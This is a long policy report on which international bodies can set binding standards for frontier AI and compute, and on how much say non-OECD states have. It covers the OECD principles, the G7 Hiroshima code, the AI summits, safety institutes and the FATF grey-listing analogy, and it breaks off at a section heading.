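# Which international bodies can set binding standards for frontier AI and compute, and what say non-OECD states have in them

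## What makes an international standard binding, and what counts as having a voice

International standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are rules, accepted jointly by several states, about how to build, test, sell or use AI systems. Governments have written many of them since 2019, at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a body of 38 mostly rich states), the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and the United Nations, and at a series of AI summits. Most are recommendations, which states and companies can ignore without breaking the law. Few of these bodies can impose obligations concerning the most advanced AI, and it is often unclear how much states outside the OECD can shape those obligations.

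Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest AI models. The Next Web (2026), covering the first findings of the UN's scientific panel on AI, put the American share of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers at around three-quarters and the Chinese share at roughly 15%. These models also affect people in other countries. A model running in a Virginia data centre can tutor a pupil in Nairobi, and a criminal can use it to attack a hospital in Lima. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Nighat Dad, who has sat on the UN panel, said that a small group of developers and their home governments have the power to slow the technology down.

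### How a rule comes to bind

An international standard usually becomes binding through a treaty, a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. Consent normally takes two steps. First a minister or ambassador signs, which commits the state to little more than not undermining the treaty in the meantime. Then the state ratifies, often after a vote in parliament, and formally accepts the obligations. The treaty starts to bind its parties when it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. This can take years. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of these rules, was adopted in 1969 and needed 35 ratifications to enter into force, which it did in 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. A treaty creates duties only for the governments of states that join it, so an AI treaty would normally affect a developer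 in California only if the United States joined it and gave it effect in American law.

Some bodies can bind a member state without ratification, even to a decision it argued against, because their members consented in advance. Every UN member agreed, on joining, to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and EU members agreed that EU institutions may pass many kinds of law over the objections of a minority.

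A government can also legislate alone. Domestic law binds companies directly, including foreign companies that want to sell in that market, and other governments have no vote on it. The remaining route is economic pressure, where a rule with no legal force can still compel a country to comply if it would otherwise lose buyers, suppliers or banks. Whether to call that "binding" is partly a matter of preference. A government that complies to keep its access to a market may have less freedom than one under a treaty, since many treaties have an exit clause.

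Whether a standard is legally binding does not determine whether it is enforced. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned its parties from keeping biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, a party from the start, ran a large secret programme for years. The Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for rough diamonds that began in 2003, is not a treaty, but its participants agree to trade rough diamonds only with one another, and they enforce this through their own customs laws. When they removed the Republic of the Congo in 2004, it lost its lawful export market until they readmitted it.

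Nearly all international AI governance is soft law, meaning recommendations, codes and declarations that states or companies accept without a legal duty to comply. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group formed in October 2023, listed 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI. Of these, 23 were binding, but they were general treaties on matters such as human rights, labour and trade. A further 29 UN documents dealt with AI specifically, and none of them was binding. A later catalogue, the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, classes six of its 103 documents as binding: the EU's AI Act and its 2026 amendment, the Council of Europe's AI convention and three national statutes. The compilers chose which documents to include, so the ratio means little, but only one of the six binding texts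 is an AI treaty.

New soft law continues to appear. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed a French-sponsored call for AI safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that the call had no means of enforcement. An Indian Express opinion article, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, describes the international layer of AI governance as "vocabulary without obligation" but sees some value in voluntary texts. Its example is the 11 voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace that a UN expert group produced in 2015. Nobody enforces them, but the writer thinks they built habits of consultation and a common language.

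According to feedback from the Advisory Body's 2024 consultations, monitoring, verification (checks by someone other than the regulated party) and enforcement would first require treaty obligations, and nobody had yet made the case for institutions with those powers over AI as a technology.

### Frontier AI, compute and thresholds

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but the term still has no agreed legal definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) distinguishes three approaches to defining it. The first compares a model with the best existing ones, which keeps the definition current but gives courts no fixed criterion. The second asks whether a model could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, which nobody can know without testing the model. The third, which legislators have tended to prefer, sets a numerical threshold.

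The number counts compute, the chips and computing work that go into training and running AI models. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), above which a rule applies. For a standard language model a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and $D$ the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text comes to about $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the EU's line of $10^{25}$. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, it would be over.

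Developers can make this calculation before training starts, which is a large part of its appeal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) grants that training compute is only a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look, not to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The proxy is also getting worse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out the objection of the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Developers can also fine-tune a smaller model, typically for less than 1% of the original training compute, or let a finished model compute for longer on each question. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime it compared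 attaches duties to training and none to inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it.

For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that any legal threshold needs a way to change over time. This is a drafting detail in national law, but in a treaty it affects which states hold power. Amending a treaty's main text may require a new round of ratifications, so the practical alternative is to let a committee adjust the threshold. The states on that committee then decide which models the treaty covers.

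Safety standards and compute standards are easily confused. A safety standard requires a developer to test a model, report on it or limit its deployment. A compute standard governs who may obtain advanced chips, or requires someone to report a large training run. The EU's threshold is a safety standard because it triggers safety duties, although it is set as a number of operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also notes a type of threshold based on possessing computing infrastructure, regardless of how it is used. Safety standards of this sort apply to a small number of companies, while compute standards also affect chip makers, cloud providers and data-centre owners. Compute standards are the more immediate concern for most states, because a country without a frontier developer has no company to put under a testing duty but still needs to buy chips.

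### The ladder of voice

A state's voice is its ability to affect a rule, and it comes in degrees. The lowest is being heard, with no one required to act on what the state says. States had this degree of voice at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that Secretary-General António Guterres said at the opening that the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table". Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to Stokel-Walker.

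Drafting gives a state more influence, because officials who help to write a text choose its definitions and exceptions, and a state that signs afterwards mostly accepts them as written. Voting ranks higher still, though its value depends on who else votes and what majority the rules require. In a one-state-one-vote body with the UN's 193 members, the 155 outside the OECD could in principle easily outvote the rest. The strongest form of voice is the power to block a decision, either through a formal veto or under a consensus rule, where a single objection can be enough, although small states rarely want to be the only objector.

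Any state can refuse to join a treaty, but the treaty still binds the states that join, and its rules may affect the refuser through trade. A safety standard that neither the United States nor China accepts, however, will miss most frontier developers, so their refusal works much like a veto even in bodies that have no veto. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) listed 22 leaders who backed a September 2026 call for mandatory testing and possibly a new UN institution. They included the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the UAE, but not those of the United States or China.

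A vote also gives less influence to a government that cannot judge the proposal. If a proposal would restrict models that pass some score on a test of hacking ability, a delegation needs people who can run the test, or at least tell whether the score is meaningful. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described to Stokel-Walker a gap in expertise between the leading companies and the governments and international bodies meant to keep them in check. The September call was for countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed shared scientific capacity and a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The Indian Express article recommends that India strengthen its AI Safety Institute so that Indian evaluators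 help shape the testing regimes.

A government that cannot examine a model itself has reason to be suspicious, because it must take someone else's word on whether a restriction is meant to prevent danger or protect market share. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiation of the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had resisted language on AI safety. With the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind, they feared it would become a pretext for denying them the technology. She sees more agreement on safety now. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, similarly explains that many countries prefer the UN because they want to avoid depending on technology and rules they had no part in making.

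### Who is outside, and outside what

"Non-OECD" and "developing" are different groups. The OECD includes Mexico, Colombia, Costa Rica and Türkiye, while its non-members include China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Cyprus and Malta, which vote on EU law. Using these labels loosely can mislead. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence stated in 2024 that no developing country hosted any of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models, which is hard to reconcile with China's position unless "developing" excludes China. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, also stress the gaps in AI capability among poorer countries, and treat Pacific and Caribbean island states as a separate type.

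The most quoted figure on participation, from the same Advisory Body, is that 118 states had joined none of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. The seven were the OECD's AI principles and the G20's (both 2019), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention (2022–2024), a G7 ministers' statement (2023), and the declarations of the Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024) summits. Of the other states, 7 had joined all seven, 2 had joined six, 5 had joined five, 7 had joined four, 10 had joined three, 23 had joined two and 21 had joined one. Since every OECD member adheres to the OECD's principles, all 118 are among the 155 non-OECD states.

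One of the seven texts counted was a G7 statement, which only G7 members could issue, so at most seven states could have taken part in all seven. The Advisory Body left out regional initiatives and UN texts, and did not credit a state merely for belonging to the EU or the African Union. It also gave a seat in a drafting group the same weight as a signature on a finished declaration, so the figures measure presence, not influence. These limits do not change the finding that the 118 states were absent even from the voluntary texts.

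UN News (2025) was still using these numbers a year later, and they have since aged. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has the endorsement of 90 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Sorting the 90 by UN regional group, and setting them beside the Advisory Body's figures, gives this:

| UN regional group | Member states | In at least one of the seven initiatives, 2024 | Endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
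|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 29 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 22 | 16 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 8 | 13 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 | 24 |
| Africa | 54 | 6 | 12 |
| All | 193 | 75 | 90 |

Of the 90 endorsers, 53 are outside the OECD. Counting New Delhi as an eighth initiative would reduce the number of states in none from 118 to 102 at most. That is a real increase in participation, but 42 of Africa's 54 states did not endorse, and the text calls its principles "voluntary and non-binding". Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) asked what so many signatures mean for governance led by the Global South. A July 2026 agreement may matter more. Twenty-nine countries signed it to set up a new body that China had proposed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree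 to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Five questions allow a comparison between bodies as unlike as a summit and the Security Council:

1. Whom does the rule bind? It may be states, companies, both or nobody, and by any of the four routes: treaty, a decision under existing powers, domestic law or economic pressure.
2. Does it reach the developers of frontier models? A treaty can have a hundred parties and miss every one of them.
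3. What happens on a breach, and who would find out?
4. How long did it take from proposal to effect? The clock starts at the first formal proposal and stops when the duty applies, which can be years after the signing ceremony.
5. What can non-OECD states decide? The answer is a place on the ladder, from being heard to blocking, and it can differ between China and Chad.

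## The OECD, the G7 and the AI summits: voluntary standards

The OECD's Council can adopt a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain, or a Recommendation, which has no legal force. On AI, it has adopted a Recommendation but no Decision. The G7 and the AI summits have no founding treaty and cannot bind anyone. Since 2023 they have added voluntary texts of their own, some addressed directly to the companies that build frontier models.

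### The OECD's AI Principles

According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their work into a draft, approved it in mid-March and sent it to the Council, where ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. Under the OECD's founding convention the Council acts by mutual agreement, so any member can block a recommendation by objecting, but not by abstaining.

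The Recommendation has five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI and five policies for governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for changes in the labour market. Under the principle on safety, people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The Council added that clause in May 2024, when it revised the text with generative AI in mind. The Recommendation sets no compute threshold or duty to test, and it treats frontier models like any other AI system.

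Governments that accept the Recommendation, called adherents, make a political commitment, and the OECD expects them to "do their best" to implement the text. No other government can bring a complaint against an adherent that does nothing. Supervision is light, especially as the digital policy committee, which reports to the Council on how adherents are applying the text, also drafted it. The committee's first report, in 2024, concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained relevant. The next report is due by 2029, and after that the committee need report only once every ten years.

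At Osaka in June 2019, weeks after the OECD adopted its principles, G20 leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. Eight G20 members were then outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa), and they endorsed wording that an OECD committee had written.

The Recommendation's definition of an AI system is probably the part with the most legal effect. The current version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The committee approved this version on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act that December, and Article 3 of the Act follows the OECD's wording closely, as does Article 2 of the Council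 of Europe's AI convention. The OECD definition therefore helps determine which products a binding EU regulation covers, although it has no legal force of its own. Those include products from countries that had no part in writing the definition.

Few non-OECD states have adhered to the OECD's AI Principles. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) listed six non-members at the start: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD. An OECD (2024) report to the Council listed eight non-members as of December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. These eight, the 38 members and the EU make up the 47 adherents in an OECD (2024) announcement from May 2024. The eight are about one in twenty of the world's non-OECD states, and Egypt was the only African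 state among them.

Non-OECD states that adhere to the AI principles have little say over their content. An OECD committee can invite non-members to its meetings, where their officials may argue over a draft, but only members can adopt or block it in the Council. Singapore and Egypt could not have stopped the Council from changing the definition of an AI system in 2023 or the principles in 2024, and could only have withdrawn if they objected.

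India joined the OECD's discussions of AI through the Global Partnership on AI, of which it was a founding member. Canada, France and 13 partners launched this forum in June 2020 to run expert projects on AI policy. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work and kept its name. The merged body had 44 member countries: the 38 in the OECD, plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All take part in its meetings on an equal footing. India was not among the eight adherents, so the merger gave it a regular place in the OECD's AI discussions without OECD membership, as it did Senegal and Serbia. None of the six non-OECD members gained a vote in the OECD Council, which still adopts the Recommendation and any changes to it. The partnership itself produces reports and declarations.

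### The G7's Hiroshima code

The OECD's principles apply to AI in general, while the G7's code of conduct is for organisations developing the most advanced systems. G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and published the International Code of Conduct on 30 October that year. The code is voluntary and lists 11 actions for developers. These include looking for risks before and after release, publishing a model's capabilities and limitations, sharing information about incidents, protecting the model against theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

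At first the G7 had no way of knowing whether anyone followed the code. In March 2024 its ministers met in Trento and asked the OECD to devise a way to monitor voluntary use, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* dates the pilot to the middle of that year and the launch to the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The reporting framework is a questionnaire. It covers, among other subjects, how an organisation identifies risks, secures its information, authenticates content and governs itself, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* describes. The first 19 sets of answers appeared in April 2025, nearly 18 months after the code.

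Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese groups, had promised at the launch to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). The deadline for the first round was 15 April 2025, and most reported within about a week of it. The OECD's public register dates Amazon's report to 31 October, six and a half months late.

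By 19 November 2026 the register held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The growth followed the OECD's launch of a second version of the questionnaire in June 2026. The OECD designed this version to attract a wider range of organisations, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and it has done so. Those that filed in 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. French organisations supplied ten of the 2026 reports, more than any other country, in the year of France's G7 presidency. But Mistral, the best-known French developer of frontier models, has not filed a report, and neither has any Chinese developer. Only two organisations from outside the OECD have ever reported: Infosys, an Indian IT company, and MGOIT of Romania.

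The OECD publishes the answers as it receives them. It "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions, and inclusion on the register is not a certification. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) summarises the OECD's first analysis of the reports as a group, which found, based on the organisations' own accounts, that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their models. A second analysis will cover reports received by 1 September 2026.

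A company that does not report suffers no formal consequence. The OECD invites annual updates, but SoftBank and Preferred Networks, two Japanese companies that kept their promise in 2025, had no 2026 report on the register by late November. Reporting may still be useful. Participants described internal benefits, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and journalists and customers can hold a company to its published answers. In countries with laws against deceptive business statements, a false answer could also get a company into legal trouble. Not reporting carries no such risk, which gives a developer with poor practices a reason not to take part.

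The G7 wrote the code alone. In May 2024, six months after the text was finished, Japan gathered a "Friends Group" of about 50 governments to support it, including those of India, Kenya and Singapore.

### The summits from Bletchley to the Paris Call

The summits brought in more countries, including China at first, and companies signed texts alongside governments. The table shows how many states signed each meeting's main text, excluding the EU and other organisations. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement, which had more signatories than the leaders' declaration.

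| Text | Date | States | Outside the OECD | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 | 12 | yes | yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 | 10 | yes | no |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | 58 | 27 | no | yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 90 | 53 | yes | yes |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 9 | 2 | no | no |

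At Bletchley Park, in England, the signatories agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that they would keep meeting. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading companies, without China, reached a more concrete agreement that governments should help test new models before release. Singapore was the only government in that group from outside the OECD. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the big developers had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models. By the end of that year, though, the British and American institutes had jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

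The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how well the known safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and governments including those of China, India, Kenya and Nigeria have nominated members of its advisory panel. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations. For a government with no evaluators of its own, it is mainly useful as a free and fairly independent reading of the evidence, but it cannot show whether a particular new model is safe.

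The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at Seoul, are the most specific promises made at any summit. The signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, so the commitments cover developers whose governments had no part in the G7 code. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, to state in it what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 20 companies had signed, including two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with a published framework.

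Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published safety information about it only some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The dispute went no further because no body existed to settle it.

The Paris summit of February 2025, which France and India co-chaired, shifted the summits' focus. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Canada, Prime Minister's Office, 2025) has priorities such as widening access to AI, avoiding market concentration, and addressing AI's effects on jobs and energy use. The statement announced a platform to support public-interest AI and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. The French presidency's list of signatories includes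 Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and Thailand. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain did not sign.

The US and Britain stayed out of the Paris summit's agreement for different reasons. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, recalls that US Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" at the summit, while a British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. Olson argues that Paris should have turned the specific testing commitments secured at Bletchley and Seoul into requirements with a deadline. A government worried mainly about being left without the technology might well have preferred the Paris agenda.

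The New Delhi summit went further in the same direction a year later. Both the United States and China endorsed its declaration. The summit also produced a charter on spreading access to AI and voluntary commitments by companies to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The OECD and Japan sought support there for the Hiroshima framework, at an event the OECD hosted with Infosys.

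Each host has had great influence over its summit's agenda, because the series has no charter or secretariat. The host decides whom to invite, and its officials draft the summit's texts. That gives a country like India real power for a year, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the previous summit's promises were kept. Japan also hopes to host a summit and has the support of President Emmanuel Macron of France, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) noted in April.

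On 9 November 2026, Macron convened a smaller meeting that focused again on safety. It followed up talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six signatory states that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, as did smaller firms such as Cohere and Hugging Face. The US Treasury secretary attended, but his government did not sign. BetaKit's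 *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, and report serious incidents to one another. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to have ways to shut a model down, including during training and while only their own staff are using it. Covering internal use matters because a company can run a powerful model internally for months before release. The text lists several earlier initiatives it builds on, including the Seoul commitments and *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the President of the Republic of Finland.

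The qualifications are broad, however. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements, so a company that gives outsiders little access today could argue that it already complies. Signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so the promise adds nothing in a country whose authorities have done neither. Governments and companies will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the Élysée's communiqué.

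Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). It is too early to know whether he is right about this declaration. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, which would bring China, India, Brazil and South Africa into the discussion.

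### The network of AI safety institutes

An existing network of government testing bodies would do much of the work the Paris Call foresees. Governments agreed at Seoul to create it, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Two of its ten founding members, Kenya and Singapore, are from outside the OECD. The others are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

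The founding members had very unequal resources. Britain started its institute with £100 million, and Canada set aside C$50 million over five years. Singapore gave the role to an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had begun with S$50 million. Kenya had no dedicated institute when the network first met. Access to models is just as uneven, because it depends on agreements between individual institutes and companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements with the American and British institutes, which let them test o1 and Claude before release. The network's arrangements do not oblige developers to give Kenya the same access, or require the British and Americans to share everything they find.

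The network's joint exercises have avoided this problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In one that Singapore led in 2025, institutes tested two such models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and found that the safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Kenya made a technical contribution that most richer members could not easily have made. The exercise is also the nearest any non-OECD state has come, within these clubs, to writing the tests that a frontier model must face. But the models were already public, and the results were not binding on anyone.

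### Whether clubs are as quick and competent as they claim

People who defend clubs argue that a few like-minded governments with technical staff can agree quickly, while a technology that changes every few months will outrun a treaty. They are right that clubs can write texts quickly. The OECD took a year to produce its principles and 23 days to move a new definition from committee to Council. The G7 produced its code in under six months, and France went from Évian to the Paris Call in under five.

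The texts have taken longer to carry out than to write. The Hiroshima code was written in less than half a year, but companies had no standard reporting form for another 15 months, and in November 2026, three years after the code, no one was verifying their answers. The summits have a similar record on testing, with pre-release access coming about a year after the promise and mostly for two institutes. A club can agree on a text quickly because the text requires little of its members. It loses most of that speed advantage once the text requires companies to open their models or governments to pay for inspectors.

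The claim about small numbers is also weaker than it looks, since the OECD reached agreement among 36 members in 2019. It does have permanent staff and committees that routinely revise texts. An OECD review of its standard-setting counted 16 new or updated instruments in one year, including the revised AI Recommendation. A larger organisation could set up similar staff and committees if its members paid for them, but the agreement on basic aims that OECD members start from would be harder to copy.

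On this evidence, critics of the clubs are right about sanctions. A club could punish outsiders or defectors by restricting access to its markets, as financial clubs have done, but none of these AI bodies has tried. They have mostly relied on publicity, which has worked best on companies that were already willing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported under the Hiroshima code in both years and signed the Paris Call. The developers that most need scrutiny may be among those that never volunteered.

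The complaint about exclusion needs qualifying, because the share of signatory states from outside the OECD rose from 43% at Bletchley to 59% at New Delhi. But the more specific safety commitments came from narrower gatherings or from companies, and the two largest declarations contained the least on frontier models. Bletchley is some evidence that wide participation does not in itself weaken a text, since 28 states, including China, accepted language there about catastrophic harm. The number of signatories alone cannot explain the weaker texts, because France and India chose different priorities for their summits and the US government's attitude to AI safety changed after January 2025.

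Leaving countries out is a practical problem as well as a question of fairness. The language tests found weaknesses that an English-speaking institute would probably have missed, and a code without Chinese developers now leaves out a large part of the frontier. The three Chinese signatures on the Seoul commitments suggest that some of these companies might accept a voluntary standard on frontier safety, but no Chinese names appear on the Hiroshima register or the Paris Call.

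### The five questions

1. **Who is bound?** Nobody. The OECD's definition of an AI system has legal force only where binding laws have borrowed it.
2. **Does the rule reach frontier developers?** Yes, if they volunteer. The Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call all address them directly.
3. **What happens on a breach?** Bad publicity at most, and only if an outsider notices.
4. **How long did it take?** Five to twelve months for a text. No legal duty ever followed, and public reporting under the Hiroshima code began 23 months after the G7 launched the process.
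5. **What can non-OECD states decide?** Nothing in the G7. In the OECD they are heard and may comment on drafts. At the summits they can refuse to sign, and India, as host, could set the agenda. Singapore and Kenya help to design joint tests, which is more than China or Chad can do in any of these bodies.

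## How financial clubs came to bind non-members

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies on publicity to get its standards followed, as the AI clubs have. Its recommendations against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation are soft law, and it cannot fine anyone. Yet non-member governments rewrite their criminal codes and company registers to satisfy it, because foreign banks take account of what it publishes.

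### How a listing works

The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries set up FATF in 1989, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper. All 15 founding countries belonged to the OECD. Within a year they had published 40 recommendations, including that governments make money laundering a crime and that banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

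Launderers could use banks in other countries, so FATF's founders needed those countries to follow the same rules. Nine regional bodies, such as GIABA in West Africa and MONEYVAL in Europe, adopted the recommendations and began evaluating their own members. Together with FATF, they now cover more than 200 countries and territories, most of which had no part in writing the original recommendations.

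The evaluators are officials from other governments. There are usually about five, including a lawyer, a financial expert and someone from law enforcement. They study the country's laws, visit for around ten working days and judge whether the laws work in practice. At least 27 weeks later, the plenary, the meeting of the member governments, discusses the report and settles its wording. A country with poor results normally has a year or more to improve before FATF decides whether to list it. Iraq's report dates from November 2024, and FATF listed the country in June 2026.

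FATF updates two lists three times a year. The grey list names countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to an action plan, and the black list names those that have not done enough to fix theirs. Côte d'Ivoire went on the grey list on 25 October 2024. It agreed to supervise banks more closely, improve access to information about who owns companies, and prosecute more money laundering (allAfrica, *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms*, 2026). In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete. After assessors visited to check, FATF removed the country on 30 October.

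The pressure comes mostly from banks. FATF's June 2026 statement, *grey list* (2026), does not call for extra checks on the listed countries, and it discourages cutting off whole classes of customers. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks' duties come from US law, which requires them to weigh the risks of the countries they deal with. But many banks build the list into automated compliance systems, so a country's risk rating changes when FATF publishes. Some banks decide that a small foreign bank is no longer worth the cost of checking and close the account through which it made its dollar payments, though no government has ordered them to. The black list is harsher, with FATF asking all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to apply stricter checks to business with Myanmar.

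### What a listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021). They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. A country with weak regulators, or one in a crisis, might lose foreign investors even without being listed. To account for this, they started with 2,842 possible control variables, built from measures such as exchange rates, credit ratings and US interest rates. They used a statistical procedure to select those that helped predict either capital inflows or grey-listing, then estimated the effect of listing with these held constant.

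They found that inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. For a country with an annual output of $100 billion, the loss would be about $1.9 billion a quarter.

That estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Only about 0.7% of the observations were grey-listings, and the result ranges from 4.8% to 8.2% depending on how many quarters around the listing one counts. Inflows also tended to recover after the initial fall. Earlier studies had found small or inconsistent effects.

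Using data on 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, Lagarda and Verastegui estimate the fall at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same imaginary country. They tried to isolate the effect of the official announcement from what investors already knew, which probably explains part of the gap. Only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned after delisting. Even the lower figure would worry a finance minister. But neither paper shows that listing reduces money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui say theirs does not measure this.

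### Who sits in the plenary and who gets listed

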